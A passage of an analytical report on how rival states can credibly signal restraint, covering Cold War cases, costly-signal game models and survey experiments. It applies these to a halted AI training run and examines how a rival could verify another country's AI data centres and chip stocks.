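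The Soviet Union responded in two opposite ways. In public, its diplomats stopped insisting on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, and in August 1971 the two superpowers proposed identical drafts of what became the Biological Weapons Convention. According to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, the superpowers had removed a ban on research and provisions for on-site inspection from an earlier British draft. In secret, at the end of 1971, the Soviet Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes the programme's aim as using genetic engineering to create germs better suited to war than natural ones. The programme violated the convention from the day the treaty came into force in 1975, and continued until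 Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, ordered it to stop in 1992.

#### What Moscow believed

Historians don't know whether Soviet leaders believed Nixon. Zilinskas explains that Moscow still keeps all the documents classified, and that the officers and officials who ran the Soviet biological weapons programme have spoken about it only to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. Most of the evidence comes from scientists in the programme's civilian branch, Biopreparat, who were not cleared to know about high-level decisions.

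Some of this evidence suggests real disbelief. Sergei Rogov, director of the Russian Academy of Sciences' institute for the study of the United States and Canada, told Western scholars years later that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever the United States did to prove them. Soviet authorities told their scientists the convention was a cover for continued American work, according to The New York Review of Books. But the same article quotes Ken Alibek, a former leading scientist in the programme, who came to think that he and his colleagues had been gullible and that the most senior officials had known the truth.

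The United States was destroying its biological weapons in public, but American intelligence made this harder for Moscow to believe. Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the United States, passed Moscow false reports that the Americans were running a hidden biological weapons programme. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff brought this deception to wider notice and asked in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) whether the Americans had been too clever. Leitenberg and Zilinskas think that Soviet officials made more of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the United States was doing so too, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

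The false reports probably don't explain the whole Soviet programme. Moscow had been working on biological weapons since the 1920s, and Zilinskas describes a motive that had little to do with American intentions: Soviet biology had fallen behind, and its leading scientists stressed the military uses of genetic engineering to win state support. Some leaders may have disbelieved Nixon, while others may have believed him and seen a chance to get ahead.

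Nixon also gave up little by renouncing biological weapons, so a president who planned to cheat could have made the same speech. His science advisers had told him that the weapons were slow, unreliable and of little use on the battlefield, and the United States kept its chemical weapons and its enormous nuclear arsenal.

### Why an absence is ambiguous

In each case, one government wanted its rival to draw a conclusion from something that had stopped or gone away. A state that halted an AI training run would want the same. But activity can also stop because a state is hiding something or preparing for war.

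Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for reactions to a discovery he had helped to make about nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms. He found none, and almost nothing else about fission either. The best-known physicists in the field had all stopped publishing on it, so Flyorov concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and that April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. He was right about the secrecy, because physicists in the United States had agreed to hold back their papers. (His letter was only one influence on Stalin, whose spies were sending more direct evidence.)

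The Soviet air force's pause in flying in November 1983 was more confusing. NATO was holding Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the release of nuclear weapons. From 4 to 10 November, Soviet air units suspended all flights except intelligence missions. A presidential review board concluded in 1990 that they probably did so to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat, according to documents published by the U.S. State Department. Strategic Air Command had suspended its own training flights for much the same purpose in October 1969.

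At the time, American analysts saw nothing odd in the lack of Soviet flights. Leonard Perroots, who was head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe during the exercise, explained why in *End of Tour Report Addendum* (1989). The Soviet alert began on a Wednesday night, and nobody flew on the Thursday or Friday. The weekend followed, and the Monday was the anniversary of the Russian Revolution. He wrote that the lack of flying "could always be explained". Photographs of fully armed fighters at an East German base prompted a warning only around 9 November, when the stand-down had already lasted about a week.

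A simple rule from probability theory covers both Flyorov's silence and Perroots's:

odds of preparation after the silence = odds before × (chance of silence if preparing ÷ chance of silence if not preparing)

Suppose an air force that is preparing for war always stops flying. One that isn't preparing might also stop on nine holiday weekends in ten, so a stop then multiplies the odds of war preparations by only about 1.1. If it would stop in only one ordinary week in fifty, a stop in such a week would multiply those odds by 50. Perroots suggested moving the NATO exercise away from the November holiday for this reason. Flyorov's inference was strong because physicists in a busy field rarely all stop publishing by chance.

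The same rule applies to reassurance. Even when a rival can clearly see a halt, it learns nothing from the halt if a deceiver would have halted too.

Analysts still disagree about what the Soviet stand-down meant. The review board thought Soviet commanders may have feared that NATO would use the exercise as cover for a real attack. The CIA's *Comments on Memorandum of Lieutenant General Perroots* reports that some of the agency's analysts believed Moscow wanted Washington to notice its activities and become more conciliatory. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) rejects the idea that war was close. It cites East German and Czechoslovak reports that treated the exercise as routine, and Soviet generals who later recalled no fear of an attack. An American intelligence estimate from 1984 reached a similar view, partly because Moscow had raised readiness only in selected air units. The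 review board was less sure, because Soviet commanders had ordered many of their steps in secret and American intelligence might have missed others.

Miles has the better evidence about what Soviet leaders thought, but the Americans didn't have it in November 1983. Perroots advised his commander not to raise the American alert, and later admitted he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known how much the Soviets were doing.

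### Osgood's graduated steps

Because a single act of restraint is so easy to explain away, a state might do better with a series of them. Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, proposed this around 1960 and called it graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. As *Arms Control without Treaties* (Bunn and Holloway, 1998) describes it, a state announces that it wants to reduce tension, takes a small conciliatory step and invites its rival to respond however it chooses. If the rival does not respond, the state still takes further steps for a while. If the rival takes advantage, the state pulls back or retaliates.

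Bunn and Holloway compare GRIT with two other strategies. Under tit-for-tat, a state takes one cooperative step and takes another only if its rival responds. Under conditional reciprocity, a state tells its rival exactly what it wants in return and acts only if the rival provides it. They cite statistical research that found GRIT much more effective than tit-for-tat, apparently because one friendly act isn't enough to shift a large bureaucracy. However, their review of Cold War cases suggests that conditional offers worked best. In June 1963, for instance, Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech much in Osgood's spirit, but he promised to stop testing in the atmosphere only as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The two countries agreed on a treaty that summer.

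The 1985 moratorium is the closest of the three cases to GRIT. Gorbachev announced it in advance and renewed it repeatedly without getting an American halt in return. The strategy failed in the short run. If Collins is right about its effect on Western distrust, it eventually worked as Osgood hoped, but it took years, and a government in a crisis may have only days. Khrushchev, who was less patient, had cut Soviet forces by more than two million men between 1953 and 1961, but the Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as propaganda that economic problems had forced on him. He also kept boasting about his missiles and promising to bury capitalism, which probably made the cuts less convincing.

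In 1991 Bush announced most of his measures at once and told Gorbachev which steps he wanted in return. He could skip the gradual approach because there was much less distrust to overcome.

Osgood's rule about pulling back protects a state only if it notices that its rival is exploiting it. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme while the United States was dismantling its own. When both sides' activities are hard to see, a state that shows restraint can't convince its rival that it is doing so, and can't easily tell when to stop holding back.

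### Visibility, cost or politics?

Gorbachev's reply in the 1991 exchange also included a new one-year halt to Soviet nuclear tests. Bidgood and Revill cite the physicist Frank von Hippel, who credits this halt with prompting a bill in Congress to suspend American tests. The bill became law in October 1992.

| Act | Could the rival check it? | Relations at the time | What the rival did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
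| Biological weapons, 1969 | Barely | Hostile, but soon to improve | Signed a treaty and secretly expanded its own programme |
| Soviet test halt, 1985 | Mostly | Distrustful | Went on testing |
| Bombers off alert, 1991 | Mostly | Good | Did the same within eight days |
| Tactical weapons, 1991 | Barely | Good | Promised similar cuts within eight days |
| Soviet test halt, 1991 | Mostly | Good | Halted its own tests within a year |

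Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests twice, and seismometers could detect a violation equally well both times. The United States refused to join him in 1985 but stopped its own tests after 1991, when relations had improved and the American nuclear build-up had largely finished. Political context therefore explains the American response better than visibility does. Bush later offered restraint on both bombers and tactical weapons in a single speech. Moscow could check one far better than the other, but Gorbachev matched both.

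Visibility seems to have mattered more later. Russia and the United States kept arguing for years about where the tactical warheads were and how many were left. In the biological case, neither government could easily correct its mistakes about the other, so a false report from a double agent could outweigh the public destruction of real weapons.

These cases are less informative about cost, because in each one people had reason to think the sender no longer much needed what it was giving up. Bidgood and Revill advise governments to choose measures that are costly and hard to reverse, which fits the theory of costly signals. But none of their three cases shows what happens when a state gives up something that both it and its rival know is valuable.

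Bidgood and Revill conclude that a rival will read such signals correctly only if there is already a fair amount of trust. That would be discouraging for a state in a crisis, which needs to reassure its rival because there is so little trust. However, they offer their findings only as hypotheses, and three cases can't support much more. If visibility, cost and relations could each be high or low, there would be eight possible combinations, only a few of which have occurred. It is also impossible to tell which cause mattered most in 1991, when relations were good, money was short, the weapons were ageing and the two presidents knew each other well. All three acts took place outside an acute crisis, and their senders announced them publicly, so the study misses any government that held back quietly and whose rival never noticed.

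## Why is restraint harder to prove than resolve?

In 1985, Reagan's officials distrusted Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing. Many Soviet officials distrusted Bush's offer in 1991, even though relations were friendlier by then. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that governments should expect such distrust because restraint is generally harder to prove than resolve.

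To prove either resolve or restraint, an honest state has to do something that a dishonest one would avoid. A state that fakes resolve is a bluffer that would back down if its rival stood firm, while a state that fakes restraint is hostile and hiding its plans. Yoder gives three reasons why the hostile state is harder to expose: its power may be growing, the available signals hurt honest states too, and its rival may not know which of the hostile state's aims explains its behaviour.

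In a crisis, a state may have to signal both resolve and restraint. In the example of A and B, two nuclear-armed states in a dispute over an island, A wants B to believe that A would fight for the island but would not use AI to disarm B. Yoder recalls the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that the threat "stop or I'll shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will save them.

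### Growing power

A state that is getting stronger has good reason to behave well while it is still weak, whatever it wants in the long run. If it reveals hostile aims too early, its rival may act to stop its rise. Once it is strong, it has much less to fear, so its good behaviour today is a poor guide to what it will do later.

Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s, which was cooperating with American-led institutions and had done little to challenge them. Some American observers pointed out that a hostile China would have done the same, because cooperation kept its economy growing and gave Washington no cause to contain it. The United States began to hedge, though it did not attack.

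Growing power has the opposite effect on signals of resolve. A rising state that is willing to fight over an island today will be even more willing when it is stronger. One that is not yet willing to fight can back down and try again later on better terms, so it has less reason to bluff. A rival can therefore take a rising state's firm stand fairly seriously.

Yoder leaves room for rising states to reassure their rivals sometimes. In formal models, a rival can still learn enough from a rising state's signals to prevent all-out preventive war between states with compatible goals, though often not enough to prevent lesser conflict. The rival can also give a hostile state less reason to pretend to be friendly. It might apply limited containment whatever the rising state does, so that a hostile state can't escape all opposition by behaving well. Or it might pull back from one region and watch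 what the rising state does with its new freedom.

### Signals that expose an honest sender

A government that means to fight can vow to do so in public as strongly as it likes, because it doesn't expect to break its word. Fearon concluded that a half-hearted vow therefore looks weak, since a resolved leader would have made a stronger one. A bluffer then has to make an equally strong vow and risk the full penalty for breaking it, or reveal that it is bluffing. Military preparations work in a similar way, since a state that intends to fight expects to use the forces it has bought.

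Signalling restraint is usually riskier for an honest state than signalling resolve. Scholars have suggested that a state could show restraint by cutting its forces, passing up easy chances to expand, or accepting an arms agreement that favours its rival. Each of these steps, like lowering a nuclear alert, can leave a peaceful state more exposed to its rival or to a third country. An honest government may therefore offer only small gestures, which a hostile government can copy without giving up much.

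Buying only defensive weapons is a limited way for a state to show that it is peaceful. If defensive weapons are also the most efficient ones available, a peaceful state gives up nothing by choosing them, but many hostile states would choose them too, so the choice is weak evidence of peaceful intent. If offensive weapons are more efficient, the choice is stronger evidence, but the peaceful state gives up more by making it. In either case, the rival has to be able to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, which Yoder thinks is often impossible for the leading weapons of a period.

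A public promise of restraint is easy to make, but it isn't clear who would punish a leader for breaking it. Hawkish voters may be happy to see a promise to an adversary broken. Allies might object, but their objections matter only if the country needs those allies and they could credibly leave. Allies that fear the same rival may not object at all. A leader could instead embrace a broadly pacifist ideology, as the political scientist Andrew Kydd has suggested, but this would also restrain the country against every other threat.

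Some honest states look hostile because they are saving money. In the late nineteenth century, the United States kept its tariffs high while Britain maintained an open trading system. British leaders had trouble telling whether a stronger America would later help support that system or try to change it, because even a country that liked the system could have kept its tariffs high and let Britain bear the cost.

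Yoder bases this argument mainly on the signals scholars have proposed, and accepts that how often states use each kind is an empirical question. The argument may also be weaker in a crisis than in a long rivalry. Fearon thought leaders could tie their hands more effectively in a crisis, because the promise attaches to the person who made it and must soon be kept or broken. A promise about AI made during a crisis would lose much of this benefit, because it would have to last until the technology was ready.

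### Unclear motives

Even when a rival can see what a state has done, it may not know why. Yoder lists four reasons why China might want control of the South China Sea: natural resources, regional military power, control over shipping, and national identity. The United States has little stake in the resources or in Chinese identity, but it cares a great deal about the military balance and the trade routes. If China wanted to push the United States out of the region, it would therefore have good reason to claim that identity was its motive. Nazi Germany similarly presented its expansion in the 1930s as the reunification of ethnic Germans.

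This uncertainty also hurts states with no wider ambitions. In the nineteenth century, the United States and Britain had several disputes in the Western Hemisphere, which were settled in America's favour as American power grew. The two countries' remaining goals turned out to be largely compatible, but British officials could not have known this from the disputes.

States have more reason to be frank when they are openly bargaining. Yoder describes a model by the political scientist Robert Trager in which two states bargain over two issues. A state that says it cares most about one issue gives up much of its chance of winning the other, which makes the statement believable even without action to back it up. In the 1960s, for instance, the United States made its commitment to Berlin more convincing by admitting that it would back down over Czechoslovakia.

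A state trying to look harmless has less reason to be frank about its priorities than one trying to show resolve. Just after the Second World War, when Moscow still hoped to avoid American containment, it explained its conduct in Eastern Europe as a matter of insecurity and temporary military need. Washington later suspected a hidden motive behind Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing. If state A halted an AI training run, its rival B would have similar doubts. A might be showing restraint, but it might also have run into a technical problem or want the chips for inference.

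### Kydd's small steps

Kydd is much more hopeful than Yoder. In his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, which Yoder quotes, he wrote that signals able to separate trustworthy states from hostile ones "will always be available". On this view, if reassurance fails, the natural conclusion is that at least one side was hostile.

In these models, a trustworthy state prefers mutual cooperation to taking advantage of its partner, and an untrustworthy state prefers the reverse. Neither state knows which kind the other is, so even two trustworthy states may arm against each other out of fear. Kydd's solution is to start with a less important agreement, such as a trade treaty. If both states keep it, each has some reason to trust the other with a security treaty.

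Keeping the trade treaty is informative only if a hostile state would be tempted to break it. Suppose a hostile state would gain 10 by breaking the trade treaty, or 12 by waiting to break the later security treaty. It would wait only if it thought it had more than an 83 per cent chance of reaching the security treaty, so it might well cheat early and reveal its hostility. If the later gain were 100, a chance of just over 10 per cent would be enough to make it wait. Small cooperative steps therefore reveal much less when cheating later could win a very large prize, such as a decisive advantage in AI.

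Yoder has two further objections to Kydd's model. First, states in the model have a reason to reassure each other because there is an advantage in moving first, but neither side is steadily overtaking the other. Second, the model treats a state as friendly or hostile in general, so keeping a trade treaty counts as evidence about security, even though a state might sincerely want to trade and still want the island.

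Kydd may well be right about rivals whose relative power is stable and whose dealings are all about equally important. Neither condition holds for B if it thinks A is about to gain a decisive advantage.

### What AI adds

Patell and Guest identify two problems that powerful AI would make worse. One, which they call the power-shift problem, is that B needs to know what A would do once other countries could no longer restrain it, but A's record comes from a world in which they could. The other is that penalties that look large today could become trivial. If AI made A's economy many times bigger, A might barely notice losing a sum that would hurt it now.

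The type-shift problem is that A's intentions may change. Standard signalling models give each state a fixed type, but a real country can replace its leaders, and leaders can change their minds as their country nears dominance. No official has ever held that much power, so even A's own government might not know how it would behave once dominant. Patell and Guest think rivals may assume the worst.

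They then test all four kinds of costly signal in a simple game. A chooses a signal, and B sees it and decides whether to attack. If B does not attack, A gains a decisive advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Either type of A would lose 20 in a war. A hostile A would gain 100 by exploiting its advantage, while a restrained A would gain nothing. If there is no war and A leaves B alone, both types get 0.

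Suppose A tries to prove its restraint with a sunk cost, by burning money. A restrained A would burn up to 20 to be believed, because it would lose that much in a war. A hostile A would burn up to 120, because being believed would let it avoid the war and gain 100 later. A hostile A can therefore match any amount that a restrained A is willing to burn. Burning a larger amount, such as 50, is even less convincing, since only a hostile A would do it.

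The halted training run could signal restraint because a deceiver lost more by halting than an honest sender did. Burning money costs both the same, so B can't use it to distinguish them. Instalment costs also fail, because A has to keep paying whether or not it exploits B, so the payments give it no reason to leave B alone.

Now suppose A arranges a penalty that it will suffer only if it exploits B. With a penalty of 60, a hostile A would accept the arrangement, wait for its advantage, exploit B and still gain 40. With a penalty of 110, it would lose 10 by exploiting B, so it leaves B alone. A restrained A accepts the penalty too, because it never expects to incur it. B still can't tell which type it is facing, but neither type has a reason to exploit it.

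This works only if somebody can still enforce the penalty after A has gained its advantage. If a hostile A thought it had only a one-in-four chance of being penalised, the penalty would have to be above 400.

| Kind of cost | Would A pay more if it exploited B? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk costs | No | A hostile A would pay more than a restrained one to be believed |
| Instalment costs | No | A pays whatever it does, so its later choice doesn't change |
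| Tying hands | Yes | Voters may not care, and other countries may be too weak to punish A |
| Reducible costs | Yes | The deposit may be too small, or A may be able to seize it back |

Public promises bind a government through its reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the country that broke it, but a country with a decisive advantage might no longer need them. Breaking a promise would still have some downside, since a government might rather be admired for its prosperity than rule a resentful world, but this is unlikely to outweigh everything a hostile leader hopes to gain.

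A reducible cost, such as a deposit that A gets back if it leaves B alone, doesn't depend on anyone's disapproval. In the example, the deposit must also exceed 100 to stop a hostile A. But it is riskier for an honest sender than a promise, because in Patell and Guest's version A loses the deposit if B attacks anyway. A restrained A that put up 110 and failed to convince B would lose 130 instead of 20, which is again Yoder's problem of the exposed honest sender.

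A penalty does reveal A's type in one case. Suppose a hostile A expects to lose 30 if it leaves its advantage unused, because B would eventually build powerful AI of its own. If the penalty were 125, A would lose 25 by exploiting B, 30 by leaving B alone and 20 by fighting now. A hostile A would therefore refuse the penalty and fight, and only a restrained A would accept it. B can then be sure which type it faces, but if A is hostile there will be a war. Sunk costs don't separate the types even under these assumptions, because a hostile A would still accept a sunk cost of up to 120 for the chance to exploit B.

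Patell and Guest also consider whether A could offer a foreclosure guarantee, which would make exploitation impossible. Nobody would then have to decide how large a penalty should be. But B would have to confirm that A couldn't use any of its known AI systems for an attack and that A had no secret ones. The guarantee would also have to cover future systems that today's systems help to build.

#### If A's intentions change

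So far A's type has stayed the same. Suppose B would also lose 20 in a war, and would lose 100 if A exploited it. Waiting is better for B only if it thinks the chance of exploitation is at most 20 ÷ 100, or one in five. Even if B were certain that A's present government was restrained, it might see a 5 per cent chance each year of that government turning hostile. The risk would reach 19 per cent after four years and 23 per cent after five. If B had to decide now, it could accept A gaining an advantage in four years but not in five.

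Patell and Guest say in their appendix that changing intentions can also undo the tied-hands solution. This seems too pessimistic given their own payoffs. A penalty of 110 deters any government that would gain 100 from exploiting B, including one that became hostile recently. The danger is that new leaders might value domination so highly that the penalty would not deter them, or find a way to avoid it.

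This makes penalties more useful than they may first appear. A penalty that will still be enforceable when the advantage arrives doesn't depend on who is in office, whereas a signal that reveals only what A's leaders want today could be out of date after an election.

### When the rival has doubts

The example has assumed that A will certainly gain a decisive advantage. B may doubt that such an advantage is possible, or that A is on course to get one. Patell and Guest point out that either doubt would reduce the amount of reassurance B needs. They make the point in words, but the example can put rough numbers on it. B holds off as long as

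chance that A gains a decisive advantage × chance that A is hostile × loss from exploitation ≤ cost of war.

Suppose B initially thinks A is equally likely to be hostile or restrained. The last column of the table shows how informative A's signal would have to be, measured by how many times more likely a restrained A is to send it than a hostile A.

| B's estimate that A will gain a decisive advantage | B holds off if the chance that A is hostile is at most | How many times likelier a restrained A must be to send the signal |
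| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 20% | 4 |
| 75% | 27% | 2.75 |
| 50% | 40% | 1.5 |
| 25% | 80% | No signal needed |
| Below 20% | Any level | No signal needed |

At 50 per cent, a fairly weak signal is enough. Below 20 per cent, B would do better not to attack even if it were sure that A was hostile. If B expects to catch up eventually, A's restraint only has to last until then.

These doubts are the best reason to think A could reassure B with imperfect signals, but they may not last. If AI keeps improving quickly, B's estimate could rise from 25 to 75 per cent even if A's intentions stay the same. A would then suddenly need a strong signal, having needed none before.

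A signal of restraint could also raise a rival's estimate of the chance that the signaller will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest warn that new rules about secret weapons derived from AI might suggest that such weapons are on the way. Suppose B puts the chance that A will gain a decisive advantage at 30 per cent and the chance that A is hostile at 50 per cent. B's expected loss from holding off is 15, less than its loss from war. A then announces new rules, and B lowers its estimate that A is hostile to 30 per cent but raises its estimate of a decisive advantage to 70 per cent. The expected loss from holding off is now 21, more than the loss from war, so B would do better to attack even though it has become more confident in A's good intentions.

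### How people read costly signals

All these calculations assume that B interprets the signal as the theory predicts. Historical cases are a poor test of this, because governments receive costly signals along with much other information. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) instead reports three controlled experiments on signals of resolve. Senders randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as predicted, but receivers did not give way as the senders expected.

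In his later experiments on all four kinds of cost, Quek found that high sunk costs did make a signal more credible. The two results may be compatible, since people can find a threat more credible and still not give in to it. They suggest that A shouldn't judge its signal by the size of its sunk costs. If even signals of resolve influence the receiver less than the sender intends, a government has little reason to expect signals of restraint to work better.

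People's existing beliefs about the sender also matter. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 agreement to limit Iran's nuclear programme. Costly signals were most likely to change the minds of those who needed reassurance least, so the signals pushed opinions further apart.

In an invented example, one of B's ministers puts the chance that A is hostile at 30 per cent, and a general puts it at 70. A then halts a training run. The minister thinks a restrained government is three times as likely as a hostile one to do this, and lowers the estimate to about 13 per cent. The general thinks a hostile government would be just as likely to halt, and stays at 70. The halt has reassured only the minister, who already opposed bombing the data centres, and has widened the gap between the two estimates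 from 40 points to more than 57. If the general had interpreted the halt as the minister did, the gap would have shrunk to about 31.

Experiments on promises of restraint have produced mixed results. Studies by Levy and colleagues (2015) and Quek (2017) suggested that leaders could make such promises credible because audiences would punish them for breaking their word. According to Yoder, Takei and Paolino failed to replicate these findings in 2023. Patell and Guest report that Takei ran a survey experiment in 2025 on international reputation in East Asia and concluded that what leaders stand to lose by breaking a promise can make their assurances credible. A leader's reputation abroad may support a promise of restraint more than voters at home do, but one experiment isn't enough to establish this.

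Patell and Guest also cite a 2021 study by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, who found that a reputation for restraint makes a state's assurances more believable. This helps a government with a long record of restraint, but a government can't build such a record in the middle of a crisis. Even a good record would date from before decisive advantages were within reach, so the power-shift problem would still apply.

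Yoder also objects that the two earlier studies simulated tense disputes in which a promise accompanies a threat, so we can learn little from them about how a rising power could reassure others over decades. For a crisis like the one between A and B, this is a less serious problem than the failed replication, because such a crisis is much closer to what the experiments simulated.

#### What surveys can show about leaders

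Survey experiments assign signals to participants at random, so they can isolate a signal's effect in a way that historical cases can't. They can also show what pressure a leader might face at home after responding to a rival's restraint. The research on elites that Quek cites suggests that findings from ordinary people may partly apply to leaders.

But survey participants don't risk their country's survival if they misjudge a signal, and they don't have secret intelligence or years of experience with the rival. They also usually answer alone, whereas leaders decide with advisers. In a large group experiment by Kertzer and colleagues, groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed their minds less when new information arrived. If the same is true of judgements about restraint, a cabinet would be harder to reassure than its members would be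 individually.

The surveys also can't show whether a particular government's scepticism is mistaken. As with the sceptics in the Iran experiments, a Soviet test halt did little to change the minds of Reagan's officials. But they had some evidence for their doubts, because Khrushchev's earlier halt had not lasted.

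## What can a rival see of another country's AI programme?

Reagan's officials doubted Gorbachev's motives for halting Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, but they could use seismometers to confirm that the tests had stopped. If country A halted an AI training run today, country B might be unable to confirm that it had stopped.

B would start with its own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, which it can use without A's help. Arms-control specialists call these national technical means. B could also read A's public records, buy commercial data and recruit spies. The table begins with what is easiest to see.

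| What B wants to know | Main sources | What they show | Rough delay | Main error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What A is building, and with how much power | Satellite images, permits | Location, size, stage of construction | Days to weeks | Misreading the cooling equipment; missing small sites |
| How many chips A has | Sales figures, court cases, press investigations | Approximate national and company totals | Three months or more; over a year for smuggling | Unrecorded chips |
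| Whether a site is running | Thermal images, electricity records | Heat or power use | Hours to weeks | Confusing a half-empty site with an idle one |
| Whether it is training or doing inference | A power meter at the site | The rhythm of power use | Minutes with a meter; no limit without one | Other work with a similar rhythm |
| Who is using it | Contracts, company statements, informants | The owner, and sometimes the tenant | Months | Secret rental deals |
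| What A's best model can do | Released models, research papers, spies | Mostly what A has chosen to publish | Until release, unless a spy reports sooner | Stronger unreleased models |
| Whether it is ready for military or cyber use | Budgets, procurement records, spies | Plans and purchases | Possibly until A uses it | Mistaking a declared priority for readiness |

### Construction and power supply

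The non-profit Epoch AI runs a public database of large AI data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers find leads in sources such as news reports and company announcements, then check them against satellite images. They look for cooling equipment on or around the building, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings there with a known Amazon data centre in Indiana.

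Cooling equipment is also a good clue to a site's size, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. The researchers count the cooling units, measure their fans and use manufacturers' specifications to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. They then calculate

power of the computing equipment = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The water flow stated in a permit gave almost exactly the same figure.

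Air-quality permits can also help outsiders estimate a data centre's power demand. American developers normally have to list their backup generators when they apply for one, because diesel generators pollute the air. The generators' total capacity is often close to the site's peak demand, though this is becoming less true of the largest sites. At OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, the researchers found six figures for the power of each building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

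Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the cooling model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of it. That range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted the model using the same reference data. They also estimate that 80 per cent of their power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the model first gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

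Epoch AI's coverage of data centres has grown quickly. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) described 13 American sites with about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute. By late 2026 it covered 96 sites, whose computing equipment had a combined capacity of 15.1 gigawatts. On 3 December 2026 it estimated that its coverage included 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Epoch AI started with the largest sites, mostly in the United States, and many smaller ones attract little news coverage, so most of the remaining compute isn't necessarily secret.

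Satellite images can also show that a company's announcement is wrong. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that images from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and that the steel was nearing completion only around August. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre, but photographs from an aeroplane showed 35.

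Estimates of the power used at Colossus were less exact, ranging from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published expected capacity of 300 MW. The report's author had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the two sources aren't fully independent evidence for the method.

B could expect to see A building a giant new site long before A could use all of it. Among the sites Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, though one of the shortest times was only a company's projection. B would get much less warning if A switched an existing site to a new task.

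### How many chips does A have?

A building's power gives only a rough idea of its computing capacity, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Researchers usually express capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak performance. In Epoch AI's figures, Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, draws 1,037 MW and has 818,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 in Memphis draws only 946 MW but has 1,112,000, about 50% more per megawatt. Outsiders rarely know which chips a building holds, so Epoch AI usually infers this from what the owner had bought about three months earlier.

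Tracking sales gives a better national total, because only a few companies make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that researchers could trace all but around a million of the rest. However, knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal where it is.

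Smuggling makes the totals much less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. The researchers added up alleged diversions from court cases and press investigations, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. They also made a separate estimate from the number of dealers selling the chips in China and how many chips each sold. The two methods' medians, about 530,000 and 700,000 respectively, are fairly close for estimates of an illegal trade.

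The main uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. The researchers thought the authorities and the press might have found anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent of the diverted chips. For the same number of chips found, the low figure would mean eight times as much smuggling as the high one.

Legal sales can also quickly change a country's stock of chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that a new American policy would let Chinese buyers purchase almost a million H200 chips. It expresses doubt that Washington could do much to check how the buyers used the chips once they were in China.

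### Would anyone notice an undeclared site?

Epoch AI's researchers usually have some idea where to look. B would also worry about A's secret data centres, and the chance of noticing one depends heavily on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, because these need large cooling plants that look out of place on a fairly small building. Smaller sites can use the same kinds of cooling equipment as hospitals, hotels and offices.

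The 10 MW threshold rests mainly on one study, in which Joshua Clymer trained a computer program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program identified every site in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Searching a whole country for a data centre is harder than recognising one in a picture. If B used such a program on a million large buildings to find five hidden sites, and it wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, B would have about a thousand false alarms to investigate. The Federation of American Scientists is more pessimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten, and thinks it may not be feasible to find even very large data centres from images alone.

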